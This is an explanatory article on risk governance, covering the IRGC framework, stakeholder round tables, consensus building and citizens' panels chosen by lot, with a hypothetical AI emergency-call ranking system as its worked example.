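# Stakeholder round tables and public deliberation in AI-assisted risk governance: selection, structure and moderation

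## What risk governance is, and where round tables and AI fit in

Risk governance is the set of processes by which public and private bodies identify, assess, judge, manage and communicate about a risk. It is called "governance" rather than "government" because a ministry rarely handles a risk alone. Companies create many risks and know the technology, scientists measure the effects, and residents, patients or workers live with the results. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people or groups who can affect a risk decision or are affected by it. Much of risk governance therefore consists of organised discussion among people who would not otherwise meet. One common form is the round table, a moderated series of meetings in which representatives of organised stakeholders work on a shared problem. In recent years software has taken over parts of this work, and lately so have large language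 models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, summarise and write it.

### The five parts of the IRGC framework

The best-known framework for these processes comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation that advises policymakers. A team led by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn developed it, and the council published it in 2005. In a revised summary, IRGC (2017) defines risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity or event, and the severity of those consequences, for something that humans value. By this definition, nothing counts as a risk unless someone values what is at stake, so a technical estimate of harm can only be part of assessing it.

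Risk governance starts with pre-assessment, which defines the problem. Those responsible ask which risks and benefits are involved, who the stakeholders are and how each would describe the problem, what area and period the inquiry should cover, and which laws and scientific methods already apply. IRGC illustrates this with the American subprime mortgage crisis that began in 2007. Critics focused on banks and failing regulation, but a broader early assessment would also have considered the political pressure to extend home ownership to poorer households and the opacity of the financial products. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a cause that nobody identifies during pre-assessment will probably not be addressed later.

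Appraisal then gathers knowledge about the risk through two assessments. The risk assessment identifies the hazard, who or what is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, and estimates how likely the damage is. The concern assessment uses social science methods to find out what different groups associate with the risk, what they fear or hope to gain, and how they are likely to react. IRGC credits this combination with the recovery of the North Sea herring. Regulators had ignored early warnings before the fishery collapsed in 1975. When the warnings returned in 1995, they quickly imposed quotas, drawing on what they had learned about the fish from earlier collapses and on the concerns of the fishermen, who took part in the decision. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. This single case cannot show how much the concern assessment contributed, because the science had also improved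 and regulators had acted faster.

In characterisation and evaluation, the responsible bodies weigh these findings and reach a verdict. A risk is acceptable if it needs no reduction, tolerable if the benefits justify taking it with safeguards, and intolerable if no safeguard would be enough. The findings alone do not determine the verdict. Most experts rate the risks of nuclear power as improbable but potentially devastating, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 many countries halted or began to phase out their programmes while others kept building plants.

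Management covers choosing measures, implementing them and monitoring them, which may lead back to an earlier step. IRGC wants separate groups to handle appraisal and management, to keep both as objective and accountable as possible, but it has the two groups work together on everything else.

Communication is involved in all the other parts, and the 2017 version places it alongside stakeholder engagement and attention to social context. IRGC means a two-way exchange at every stage rather than an announcement at the end. In 2009, six days before an earthquake struck the Italian town of L'Aquila, members of a national risk commission met local authorities to discuss weeks of minor tremors. The scientists spoke of uncertainty, but the authorities urged residents to stay calm and told them that the scientists did not think a major earthquake was imminent. A court later sentenced the commission's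 members to prison for manslaughter, but higher courts cleared the scientists.

### Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity

Some risks need little discussion. Few people dispute what a seat belt does or whether it is worth wearing. Three difficulties make other risks harder to govern, and each calls for different participants.

Complexity means that a risk has many interacting causes, which are hard to trace or measure. In a large electricity grid, for example, a fault in one place can spread to the water, rail and health services that depend on the grid. But engineers can model the grid, check the models against past blackouts and narrow their disagreements. More research brings them closer to an answer, so a society can leave complexity mainly to experts.

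Uncertainty means limited knowledge of effects. Synthetic biology, the design of biological systems not found in nature, might lead to the release of a new organism into the open environment before anyone has fully assessed its effects there. Biologists can describe how much they do not know, but their training does not tell them how much benefit a society should give up to guard against an unknown harm. Too much caution would deprive patients of a new medicine that could have helped them, and too little would expose the people who live with the organism to possible harm, so both groups have a claim to take part.

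Ambiguity is disagreement over what effects mean or how much they matter. The usual example is Europe's long dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. Much of the public distrusted the safety evidence because companies had supplied it, and doubted that the crops brought lasting benefits. In 2015 the European Union gave each member state the power to restrict or ban the growing of authorised GM crops on its territory. Further studies can reduce uncertainty, but they may not settle a dispute like this, in which an expert's values carry no more authority than a farmer's or a shopper's.

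IRGC therefore recommends involving more groups as the type of difficulty changes, from outside scientists to affected stakeholders to civil society at large, and one school of practitioners matches a meeting format to each type. Most real risks combine all three difficulties, however, and the mixture can shift over time, so classifying a risk requires judgement. An agency that calls a disputed risk merely complex excludes most of the disputants from the discussion. IRGC also warns that an overly inclusive process can end in "paralysis by analysis".

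### An example: ranking emergency calls

A hypothetical European city has too few staff in its emergency call centre. *AI in Public Safety* (2023), an article from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes the problem of a dispatcher who has one police unit for a road collision, a domestic violence alert and a possible arson. A company offers the city an AI system that listens to calls to 112 (the European emergency number), estimates how urgent each is, and moves some up the queue. The city council has to decide whether to allow the system, and on what conditions.

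European law leaves the decision to the council. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, which are lawful but carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. According to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch. In the European Commission's examples, a system that merely alerts staff to a life-threatening call in the queue is high-risk, even though a human call-taker makes the decision. Software that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has moved the date to 2 December 2027.

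All three difficulties arise here. The effect of a reordered queue on ambulances across the city is complex, but engineers can simulate it. It is uncertain how the system would handle a rare emergency, a strong accent or a caller who has to whisper, and how call-takers would behave after a year of relying on its rankings. If the average wait falls but one group of callers waits longer, it is ambiguous whether that is an improvement. It is also ambiguous whether a machine should have any say in whose call comes first in the first place.

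### Inclusion and closure

Settling such a matter requires two choices, which Renn and Schweizer (2008) call inclusion and closure in *Inclusive Risk Governance*.

Inclusion is the choice of who takes part and which topics are open to discussion. Participants might include call-takers, paramedics, police, the company, patients' groups and people who speak the local language poorly. The choice of topics is easier to overlook. Suppose the convener, the body that calls the process, sets its mandate and receives its result, asks only how accurate the ranking must be. The call-takers' union may think that the centre needs more staff and no software, but this argument falls outside the mandate and would not be discussed. Renn and Schweizer therefore want participants to help frame the problem. They also ask for an equal chance to speak and a working connection to the body that will carry out the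 result.

Closure is the step in which a group ends discussion and settles on a result. The result may be a consensus, a majority recommendation, a set of options with reasons, or a record of disagreement, and it need not be the final decision on the risk. Each viewpoint added to the discussion makes a joint result harder to reach. Invited groups also do not always cooperate. Some reject the way the issue is framed and leave, and others stand to gain if the process fails. Renn and Schweizer report that trust grows most readily in local processes, where participants know one another and the issue is close at hand. This is mildly encouraging for cities, although most residents of a large city do not know one another.

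Much of the case for talking before deciding comes from the theory of deliberative democracy. In deliberation, people give reasons, hear the reasons of others and may change their minds, whereas a poll or a quick vote only counts their existing preferences. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the idea its most influential form. In Renn and Schweizer's account of him, a political decision can claim legitimacy only if it could win the consent of everyone it affects in a process of open argument. Legitimacy then depends on the procedure, in which people should judge arguments without regard to rank or bargaining power. No actual meeting fully meets this condition, so in practice it serves as a standard for judging real meetings. Renn and Schweizer also describe other purposes for participation, including collecting all the relevant knowledge and finding a bargain that leaves every party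 better off. A meeting designed for one of these purposes can easily fail at another.

The common formats differ on the two choices. At a city council hearing, the company, the union and a patients' group each state their case, officials respond, and the council alone makes the judgement. At a round table, the same organisations send representatives to several meetings, examine the evidence together and work on a joint product, perhaps a list of conditions for a trial. A moderator keeps time, gives turns and asks questions. Mediation suits a conflict that has already broken out. If the union has taken the city to court, for example, a mediator helps the two sides work towards a settlement both can sign, and may draft the text. A citizen panel, one kind of mini-public, consists of residents instead of representatives of organisations. They are drawn by lot, usually with quotas for traits such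 as age and region so that the group resembles the population. They question experts and interest groups, discuss among themselves and write recommendations.

### What AI now does

AI can be used at almost every stage. Before the first meeting, a convener can describe the project to an LLM and ask what harms it might cause and to whom. For the call-ranking system, a useful answer would include tourists, people who stammer and callers who cannot speak freely. This list is a starting point for pre-assessment, but it may omit some affected groups.

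For the other tasks, the broadest inventory is the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which sorts AI uses into nine types using 50 cases from 22 countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gathered the cases by desk research and does not present them as typical. The table regroups the uses that matter most for round tables and panels.

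| Task | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listing harms and affected groups | Suggests what could go wrong, and for whom | An LLM names callers whom a ranking system might misjudge |
| Informing participants | Rewrites, translates or answers questions | Swindon, in England, built a tool that turns technical documents into easy-to-read versions |
| Managing turns | Shares out speaking time and prompts quiet members | In Chile in 2021, an automated facilitator did this for 514 people deliberating online |
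| Moderating | Filters spam and abuse, or guides a live discussion | The office of a former Slovak president screened her social media accounts for hate speech |
| Summarising | Transcribes speech, then groups and condenses contributions | Cambridge, in England, used a tool on residents' comments about neighbourhood design |
| Drafting statements | Proposes a text that members might jointly endorse | Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an LLM system |

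The evidence behind such cases is uneven. Cambridge's consultation team estimated that its tool saved about half the time needed to analyse written comments, but this does not show whether the summaries were faithful. A 2021 experiment on Madrid's participation website reduced information overload, but its summaries of comments needed further work. The OECD also finds wide agreement in the literature that AI cannot fix the lack of a link between a participation process and the actual decision.

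In all these tasks AI is a tool, and the risk under discussion might be a flood or a pesticide. In the call-ranking case AI is itself the risk, and a round table could judge it without using any AI. AI can also play both roles at once. When a Belgian citizen panel discussed AI in 2023, its facilitators recorded the conversations and used AI to transcribe them. That seems harmless enough. It would be less so if the city's round table used summarising software from the company selling the ranking system, because the company's software would then help produce the record of its critics' objections.

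### Five views and three disputes

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the city should do next. Some think organised stakeholders should negotiate, because they know the subject and have to live with the agreement. Others want citizens chosen by lot to deliberate, without instructions from any organisation. A third group wants experts, stakeholders and citizens to work in sequence, each on the part of the problem that suits them. A newer proposal is to have AI mediate and summarise discussions so that many more people can take part. Critics of all these arrangements argue that participation, with or without AI, can hide who makes the decisions.

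The views conflict over who should take part and whether AI can represent people who are absent, how much a human or AI moderator should intervene, and what a round table should produce, given that decision-makers may not use the results.

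## The view that organised stakeholders should negotiate

Supporters of this view would tell the city council to bring together the call-takers' union, the ambulance service, the police, the company and the patients' groups to negotiate terms they can all accept. They argue that the people who will carry out a decision, or suffer from it, know things nobody else knows, and that many of them can block a plan they had no part in shaping.

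An experienced call-taker may recognise that someone who rings 112 and orders a pizza is asking for help in front of a violent partner, a possibility that an engineer testing the ranking software on clean transcripts may never think of. Such knowledge can also change the question under study. *Who's in and why?* (Reed, Graves and colleagues, 2009), a review of methods for identifying and sorting stakeholders, describes a research project on the future of the British uplands. Local organisations advised the team to concentrate on a single issue and agreed almost unanimously that it should be heather burning, because the government was then reviewing its rules on the practice.

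Stakeholders can also block a decision. The union can strike or go to court, and ambulance crews can keep to their own order of priority whatever the software recommends. Renn and Schweizer list avoiding political paralysis among the practical reasons for opening a decision to stakeholders. Groups outside a settlement may also gain influence over it. On the Beckingham Marshes, a floodplain in the English Midlands, rights over the land long favoured farming and flood control. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, gained a say by taking on a farm tenancy there to create 90 hectares of wetland.

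The two reasons do not always favour the same people. A convener who wants to avoid a strike has reason to invite only those with the means to obstruct, while one who wants knowledge has reason to invite anyone with relevant experience, including a person who once had to whisper to a call-taker.

### From positions to interests

This view relies on interest-based negotiation, a method that Roger Fisher and William Ury made famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981). The method distinguishes a party's position, which is what it demands, from its interests, which are the needs behind the demand. The union's position might be that the city must not buy the system, while its interests might be to keep the centre adequately staffed and to protect call-takers from blame for a machine's mistakes. The city can only accept or reject the position, but it can meet the interests in several ways.

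Parties also give issues different weight, which makes trades possible. Suppose the company and the union disagree on whether call-takers may overrule the ranking without giving a reason, and on whether the company may use recordings of real calls to improve its software. Each side divides ten points between the two issues by importance. The union gives eight to overruling and two to the recordings, while the company gives three and seven. If they compromise halfway on both, each side gets five points. If the union gets its way on overruling and the company on the recordings, the union gets eight and the company seven. Negotiators call this creating value, though the points do not count the interests of the callers, whose voices are on the recordings.

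Each party will compare the deal with what it could get by walking away, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. MIT's *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* defines success as doing better than these alternatives, since hardly anyone gets everything they want. The guide also notes that practitioners disagree, with optimists believing that negotiators can almost always find something to trade. Pessimists reply that in many disputes there is nothing to trade, or one side is strong enough to demand what it wants or leave.

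Economists distinguish two kinds of good outcome, and Renn and Schweizer apply the distinction to risk. In the first, somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. In the second, some people lose, but the winners gain enough to be able to compensate them. Economic theory requires only that compensation be possible, but losers who take part in the negotiation will insist on receiving it. Compensation has limits in matters of safety, however. The company can pay to retrain call-takers, but money is poor compensation for a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

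In the 1970s American mediators began to apply methods from labour disputes to conflicts over land and water. In 1974 Gerald Cormick and Jane McCarthy helped farmers, residents and environmental groups reach an agreement over a planned dam on the Snoqualmie River in Washington State. This is usually regarded as the first environmental mediation in the United States. Cormick later co-wrote *Building Consensus for a Sustainable Future* (1996), a guide to putting consensus principles into practice, for Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy.

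Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar at MIT who wrote the *Short Guide*, developed these methods into what he calls consensus building, for disputes with many parties. He presents it as an alternative to parliamentary procedure, in which a meeting debates formal motions and may end with a vote of 55 to 45 per cent that leaves nearly half the room angry. Consensus in his sense means that almost everyone can live with the proposal, after a serious effort to meet the interests of those who cannot. His advice is useful on details because it draws on several decades of practice, but such experience is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar disputes handled in different ways.

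### Choosing who sits at the table

Selection starts before the parties meet. The convener hires a neutral outsider, often a mediator, to write a conflict assessment, which sets out the issues, the groups with a stake in them, and where they disagree or might agree. The assessor first interviews the obvious parties and promises not to attribute what they say to any person or organisation. A union official might admit in an interview that her members could accept the software if it came with four new posts, which she could hardly say in public before bargaining had begun.

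The assessor then asks each of these people who else could contribute to an agreement or obstruct one, and interviews the people they name. This method, called snowball sampling, works well when nobody has a complete list. In a British project on wild deer, researchers began with landowners and managers, who have the legal right to kill deer or authorise others to do so, and asked them who else the deer affected. Their answers led to a list of more than sixty organisations. But people tend to name people they know, so the choice of the first interviewees can bias the whole list. If the city's assessor begins with the police and the ambulance service, the interviews may never lead to an association of people who stammer.

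In MIT's procedure, everyone interviewed receives the draft assessment and can correct it. The draft covers the groups' concerns, a possible agenda, timetable and budget, and a recommendation on whether to negotiate at all. Advice from DataHaven adds an estimate of each party's incentive and capacity to build a consensus. A small charity, for example, may want to take part but have nobody free to attend. If the key groups refuse to meet even once to discuss the assessment, the process ends. If they do meet, they identify any missing groups whose absence would damage the credibility of the result, and each group chooses its own representative. When a group is scattered, or others challenge its choice, a neutral person can hold a meeting of its members, who select somebody by unanimous acclaim or by a large majority, such as 65 per cent.

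By this stage the list may be far too long. The uplands project identified over 200 organisations, which the researchers sorted into eight categories such as water companies, farming and grouse shooting. Conveners usually set priorities with a grid that plots interest against influence. They court the "key players", who score high on both. "Context setters" have influence but little interest, so the convener monitors them in case they disrupt the process. "Subjects" have interest but little influence. The "crowd" has little of either, and the convener can mostly leave it alone.

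The grid is quick and makes differences in power visible. But according to the 2009 review by Reed and colleagues, it tends to pick out the "usual suspects" and may marginalise powerless groups further. Analysts also do not record the judgements behind each placement, so two analysts may place the same group differently. Reed and colleagues favour a table that records each group's interest, why it has influence and in which circumstances.

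Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a finer test in 1997 to explain which stakeholders company managers notice. A group has power if it can impose its will, legitimacy if society regards its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is critical and cannot wait. Managers give most attention to groups with all three attributes and little to groups with only one. A group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power depends on a stronger ally. Callers who have to whisper are in this position, though it could change within a day if a newspaper reported that one of them had died in the queue. The test explains managers' attention fairly well, but a convener who used it to decide whom to invite would favour the groups that managers already notice.

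Neither the grid nor this test directly identifies who would be harmed. *Analyzing who is relevant to engage in environmental decision-making processes* (Reed, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds impact, whether good or bad, to interest and influence. It cites a 2021 review in which only 44 per cent of stakeholder analyses considered marginalised groups. People who stand to lose from a decision may take no interest in it because they have not heard of it, live far from the people who make it, or do not understand the language of the debate, and the grid would then place them in the crowd.

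The extra criterion takes time. Reed and his co-authors tested it in workshops of six to fourteen experts and found that participants left more of the table blank as the number of questions grew. The ratings also come from informants who know the field, so people in a neglected group may never learn how others scored them.

### Scoring the groups in the emergency-call case

The effect of the choice of criterion is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the assessor in the hypothetical city has found eight groups and scores each from 1 to 5 on exposure to harm and on influence. For exposure, 1 means that a badly ranked call would hardly hurt the group's members, and 5 means that it could easily kill one of them. For influence, 1 means that the group can hardly affect the decision, and 5 means that it could stop the system from working. The council has planned for five seats.

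| Group | Exposure | Influence | Main reasons for the scores | Seat if influence alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 5 | Officers may arrive unprepared; the force can refuse to follow the ranking | Yes |
| Ambulance service | 2 | 5 | Crews may make wasted trips; the service can also refuse | Yes |
| Company | 1 | 4 | It risks money, not safety; it can withdraw or withhold test data | Yes |
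| Call-takers' union | 3 | 4 | Members may take the blame for errors; they can strike or sue | Yes |
| Heart patients' association | 4 | 3 | Delay can kill, though a good ranking would help; doctors and journalists listen to it | Yes |
| People with speech impairments | 5 | 2 | Software may misjudge their speech; they have a small association | No |
| People who speak the local language poorly | 5 | 1 | Software may misjudge them; they have no common organisation | No |
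| Callers who cannot speak freely | 5 | 1 | Software may hear nothing urgent; they can rarely identify themselves in public | No |

Selecting by influence alone excludes the three groups most exposed to harm. The five seated groups have an average exposure score of 2.4, while every excluded group scores 5. The scores are invented, and an assessor who had spoken to other people might change any of them by a point. A single one-point change could bring the speech-impairment association level with the heart patients, but it would not seat either of the last two groups.

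Choosing by exposure alone has the opposite fault. It would exclude the police, the ambulance service and the company, and the remaining members could write excellent conditions that none of them could carry out. Adding the influence and exposure scores gives a seat to the people with speech impairments and takes one from the company, but it still excludes the two least organised groups, because great influence makes up for low exposure.

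A better rule is to seat any group that scores at least 4 on either measure. All eight groups qualify, so the council needs three more chairs. This is close to what Reed and colleagues advise in their 2024 framework. They would consider every group for some form of engagement, wherever possible, unless it has no interest, no influence and nothing to gain or lose. The rule still leaves open who would sit in the last two chairs.

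### From the first meeting to the last

How long a round table lasts depends on its task. Portland State University (2020) describes collaborative processes that finish after a few meetings, others that run for months or years, and some that become permanent bodies, such as river basin councils. The city's round table might meet once a month for eight months.

A round table first needs a mandate. Renn (2012), in *Stakeholder and Public Involvement in Environmental Policy Making*, asks for a clear task and time frame, a range of suitable options, and decision-makers willing to consider the result seriously. The council might ask on what conditions, if any, the city should try the system for a year. The words "if any" allow the union to argue for more staff within the mandate. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants,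 starts its assessment template with a similar question about whether AI is the right solution at all, given the existing technology, the users' needs and the available staff and money. If the mandate were too wide, for example because the city added the future of the whole health service, members would probably give up.

There is no ideal number of seats. American law limits a committee that negotiates a federal regulation to 25 members, unless the agency decides it needs more. The city's eight groups could each send one representative, with an alternate who reads the papers and steps in when the representative is ill. The members should write down what alternates may do, because an organisation that regularly sends two people who both speak in effect has an extra seat. The council also has to decide whether to sit at the table itself, and practitioners disagree about this. A councillor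 in the room learns early what the groups will accept, but may also steer them towards what the council already wants.

Whoever pays the mediator could gain a similar advantage. If the council pays, MIT recommends that the mediator sign a contract with the whole group, so that the council cannot use its money to dictate the outcome.

At the first meetings the members agree on ground rules, often from a draft in the conflict assessment. A course on MIT OpenCourseWare presents this as one purpose of the assessment, because the rules have more legitimacy when everyone has helped set the agenda. The rules cover behaviour in meetings, contact with journalists, how the group will decide, and what happens if it cannot agree. Every member signs them, and each organisation receives a copy. Spending two meetings out of eight on procedure lets people who distrust one another practise agreeing on small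 matters before they reach the difficult ones. The members can also declare that their agreement sets no precedent, which might persuade a company that fears every other city will demand the same conditions.

The group needs a rule on confidentiality. The company may be willing to show its error rates to the other members but not to its competitors, and a police representative may want to discuss tentative ideas without having them reported in the press. A common compromise lets members repeat outside what they heard but not who said it. If the union has already taken the city to court, the members also need legal advice on whether either side could use offers made at the table in the court case. Laws that require public bodies to meet in the open may limit how much the group can keep private.

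The next task is to agree on the facts. In joint fact-finding, the members decide together what they need to know, who should find out and by what method, and how they will treat gaps in the evidence. Otherwise, the company would bring a study in which the system saves lives and the union would bring one in which it fails. The members might ask a university team to run the software on a year of recorded calls with known outcomes and to report the results separately for callers with strong accents, speech impairments or very quiet voices. They would also agree in advance that some emergencies are too rare to draw conclusions about from a year of calls.

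A small working group can supervise the study and report back to the full table. It should include members without technical training, because they also have to understand the result and explain it to others. Even a perfect study will not settle whether a shorter average wait makes up for longer waits for some callers.

Between joint meetings, the mediator sees the parties separately. In private, a representative can give answers that would weaken her position at the table. The mediator might ask the company whether it would accept an independent audit if the contract ran for three years, and ask the union whether it would accept a trial if no call-taker could face discipline for overruling the machine. If both say yes, the mediator knows a deal is possible, even though neither side has offered anything yet. Some groups also build a value tree, a hierarchy of values and criteria, before they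 compare their options.

The members then work on a single draft text, a procedure that Fisher and Ury popularised. The mediator or a small committee writes the draft, takes it from party to party and asks each what would make it acceptable. This keeps the eight groups from each writing and defending their own ideal agreement. The revised version does not show who asked for which change, so members can judge a sentence without knowing whether it came from the company. American mediators used the procedure at Camp David in 1978, taking a text for Egypt and Israel through about 23 drafts in 13 days.

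The city's first draft might be one sentence that allows the system to reorder waiting calls during a one-year trial. The heart patients' association asks for a maximum wait for every call, because moving some calls up the queue moves others down. The union wants call-takers to be free to overrule the ranking. The company agrees but wants a record of each override to learn from. The association of people with speech impairments asks that any call the software cannot interpret go straight to a person.

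One disagreement is about future waiting times. The company is sure that no group of callers will wait longer, and the association is sure that its members will. The text can include a condition that the ranking stops if the average wait for callers with speech impairments rises by more than ten seconds in any month. If the company believes its forecast, it gives up very little by agreeing, and the association gains protection against the outcome it fears. The condition would work only if call-takers could reliably mark calls from people with speech impairments, so the fact-finding group would have to test that too.

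When the draft seems nearly ready, the mediator asks whether anyone cannot live with it, and what change would make it acceptable to them without losing anyone else's support. MIT advises groups to aim for unanimity but to settle for overwhelming support (at least about 90 per cent) if time runs out. This is meant to stop one holdout from blackmailing the rest. In a group of eight, however, one holdout leaves only 87.5 per cent in favour, so the threshold gives every member a veto. A small group would do better to agree at the start on how many dissenters it can accept.

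Before the text is final, the representatives take the draft back to their members, which often causes trouble. The union's representative has spent eight months learning why the police need a clause, but her members see only that she has conceded it. It helps if she has reported to them after every meeting, and the mediator can go with her to explain how the draft came about. The representatives then sign in their own names, even if their organisations cannot formally commit, and by signing they agree to help carry out the agreement.

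A round table usually has only an advisory role, so its agreement should state how the terms will become legally binding, perhaps as conditions in the city's contract with the company. It should also set out who will monitor the trial and what would require the members to meet again. Such follow-up is particularly important for software, which can change after the vote. Leslie and colleagues want public bodies to assess an AI system's impact on stakeholders during design, after the model has been trained and tested, and repeatedly once it is in use.

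### People outside the room

The main objection to negotiation among organised stakeholders is that it excludes residents who have no organisation behind them. Such a resident may learn of the agreement when the council announces it, and she has to trust that strangers bargained well on her behalf. More courteous negotiation would not solve this problem. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The company has one obvious interest and a staff to pursue it. Almost everyone in the city might one day ring 112, but few people would join an association to represent future callers.

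Negotiation can also harm absent people when nobody intends it. In the trade between the union and the company, both gained when the company received the recordings, but part of their gain came from the lost privacy of callers whom neither side represented. A skilled mediator who looks only for joint gains among the people present may lead them to such a deal. The people who run an organisation may also have different priorities from its members. The heart patients' association, for example, may be run by doctors who care about average survival, while a member living alone cares more about the longest possible wait.

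Defenders of round tables reply that a convener can open the process in several ways, the simplest of which is to admit observers. MIT recommends that observers sign the ground rules, that organisers post the rules on observers' participation before each meeting, and that some or all sessions end with a short period for observers' comments. An observer could have asked whether anyone had consulted the callers about their recordings. But observers have no say in the decision, and those who come will mostly be people who are free to attend and already know about the process.

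The council could offer more by funding a seat, which would pay for a representative's lost wages, an interpreter and some independent technical advice. This would probably work well for people with speech impairments, whose association can choose a representative but is short of money. People who speak the local language poorly may belong to thirty communities that have never met, and somebody would first have to bring them together. Callers who cannot speak freely would need a proxy, such as the director of a women's refuge. The *Short Guide* requires all the other participants to agree both to having a proxy and to the person chosen, so the company could reject its best-informed critic.

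Published minutes let people outside the negotiation check what happened. The *Short Guide* favours opening almost everything to the people affected at an appropriate time, including the mandate, proposals, decision rules and finances. Such openness conflicts with the confidentiality that makes the bargaining possible. Representatives may start to address their own members instead of one another if the minutes name every speaker. Without names, outsiders can still follow the arguments, but a heart patient cannot tell whether her association fought for a maximum wait or traded it for something else.

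The council could also publish the draft and invite comments from anyone while the representatives consult their members. The resident could then object before the text is final, if she hears about the draft and it is available in a language she can read.

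## The view that citizens chosen by lot should deliberate

A resident who belongs to no organisation can only comment on terms that others have negotiated. Supporters of citizen deliberation would give the seats to people like her. The council would draw a few dozen residents by lot, pay them for several days, let them question the company and the union, and ask them under what conditions, if any, software should rank emergency calls.

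Supporters of selection by lot worry that stakeholder representatives arrive with a position and answer to members who never hear the arguments against it, whereas residents drawn by lot have no members to answer to. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, adds that a lottery is more likely than an open call for volunteers to pick people whose preferences are still fairly open. Organised groups also leave out most of the people who might one day call the emergency number 112.

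An ordinary opinion poll would reach more residents, but most of them would be answering a question they had never thought about. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, wanted to know what the public would think if it had balanced information, access to experts and discussion among people who disagree. A whole city can't go through this process, but a random sample can, and its conclusions are an estimate of what an informed city would conclude. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that people who take part in Fishkin's events often change their policy preferences considerably and learn a good deal about the subject. These changes show how a whole city's views would change only if the sample resembles the city and the information is fair.

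The idea has spread widely. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by a non-profit organisation that promotes such panels, counts more than 600 of them.

### Four formats

The averages in this table come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter in a 2020 OECD study. They cover only panels that a public authority commissioned and whose members were chosen at random.

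| Format | Origin | Average size | Average length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cell | Peter Dienel, Germany, early 1970s | 24 in each cell, usually with several cells | 3.2 days | A citizens' report combining the results of all the cells |
| Citizens' jury | Ned Crosby, United States, 1971 | 34 | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | Danish Board of Technology, 1987 | 16 | 4 days | Recommendations, usually by consensus |
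| Deliberative Poll | James Fishkin, United States, 1988 | 226 | 1.6 days | Survey results from before and after the discussion |

A planning cell is one of several identical panels that work on the same question. After outbreaks of mad cow disease, Bavaria's minister for consumer protection commissioned 18 cells in 2001 and 2002, with 425 citizens in five places. As Hendriks describes it, each cell worked through the same sixteen sessions in four days, on subjects such as food additives, advertising and product safety. The citizens received about 165 dollars each. They worked mostly in groups of five, which the organisers reshuffled for every task to prevent factions and hierarchies. A man and a woman chaired each cell but did little to guide the talk, because Dienel believed that facilitation gives organisers a chance to manipulate people. The organisers then merged the results into one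 report, and citizens nominated by each cell checked the draft.

If most cells reach similar conclusions, the result probably does not depend on who was in each cell. It could still depend on the briefing, which is the same for every cell.

A citizens' jury works more like a court, with paid jurors who hear witnesses, question them and write recommendations. Crosby's original version had 12 to 24 jurors who met for several days in a row, while organisers in Canada and Australia later preferred about 40 people and a series of weekends. In 2018, a jury in the Forest of Dean, England, compared possible sites for a hospital and chose one. Crosby's organisation, the Jefferson Center, asks jurors every day whether the staff are being fair and has them write the final recommendations in their own words, according to its *Components of a Citizens Jury*.

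The consensus conference gives citizens the most control over what they hear. In the full Danish version, they spend two preparatory weekends learning about the subject, writing questions and choosing experts from a list. A four-day conference with an audience follows. The citizens question the experts for two days, then write a report and present it to decision-makers.

Danish organisers also recruited differently from many later conferences, which used random invitations. They usually advertised in newspapers for volunteers and then balanced the applicants by sex, age, social class and political preference. People who answer an advertisement probably care more about the subject than their neighbours, or have more free time, and balancing them by age and sex does not change that.

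A Deliberative Poll is the closest of the four to a research instrument. A random sample answers a survey, reads a balanced briefing, talks in small groups with moderators who don't share their own opinions, questions a panel of experts, and answers the survey again. Nobody asks the participants to agree. Researchers usually compare the change in their answers with a control group, and Stanford now also runs such discussions on an online platform. In South Korea in 2017, the government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming construction, and the government did so. The method suits that kind of question. For the emergency-call system, it could show the council how support for a trial changes once people understand it, but it would not produce a list of conditions for the contract.

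### From the invitation to the panel

Sortition, or selection by lottery, usually has two stages. The convener first sends invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters, to people or addresses picked at random. This step is more complicated in Germany, where municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers of a national panel have to choose towns before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares ways of choosing the towns, using data from the country's assembly on nutrition.

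Usually only 2 to 5 per cent of the people invited accept, so 10,000 letters might produce a pool of 200 to 500 volunteers, with too many graduates among them. The convener therefore uses quotas when drawing the panel from this pool in the second stage. A panel of 100 for the American state of Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, along with 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

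The quotas conflict with the main attraction of a lottery, which is that everybody has the same chance. If few volunteers lack a degree, each of them must have a better chance of selection than a graduate. Older selection software filled the seats one at a time and was designed only to meet the quotas. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested one widely used program of this type on ten real pools. They found that in nine of them it gave some volunteers, mostly people with several over-represented traits, almost no chance.

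The volunteers whom the old program was least likely to select could not have fully made up for this by accepting invitations more often. In the median pool, the average volunteer's chance of selection was over a hundred times the lowest one. When only 2 to 5 per cent of people accept, nobody can be a hundred times as likely to accept as the average person.

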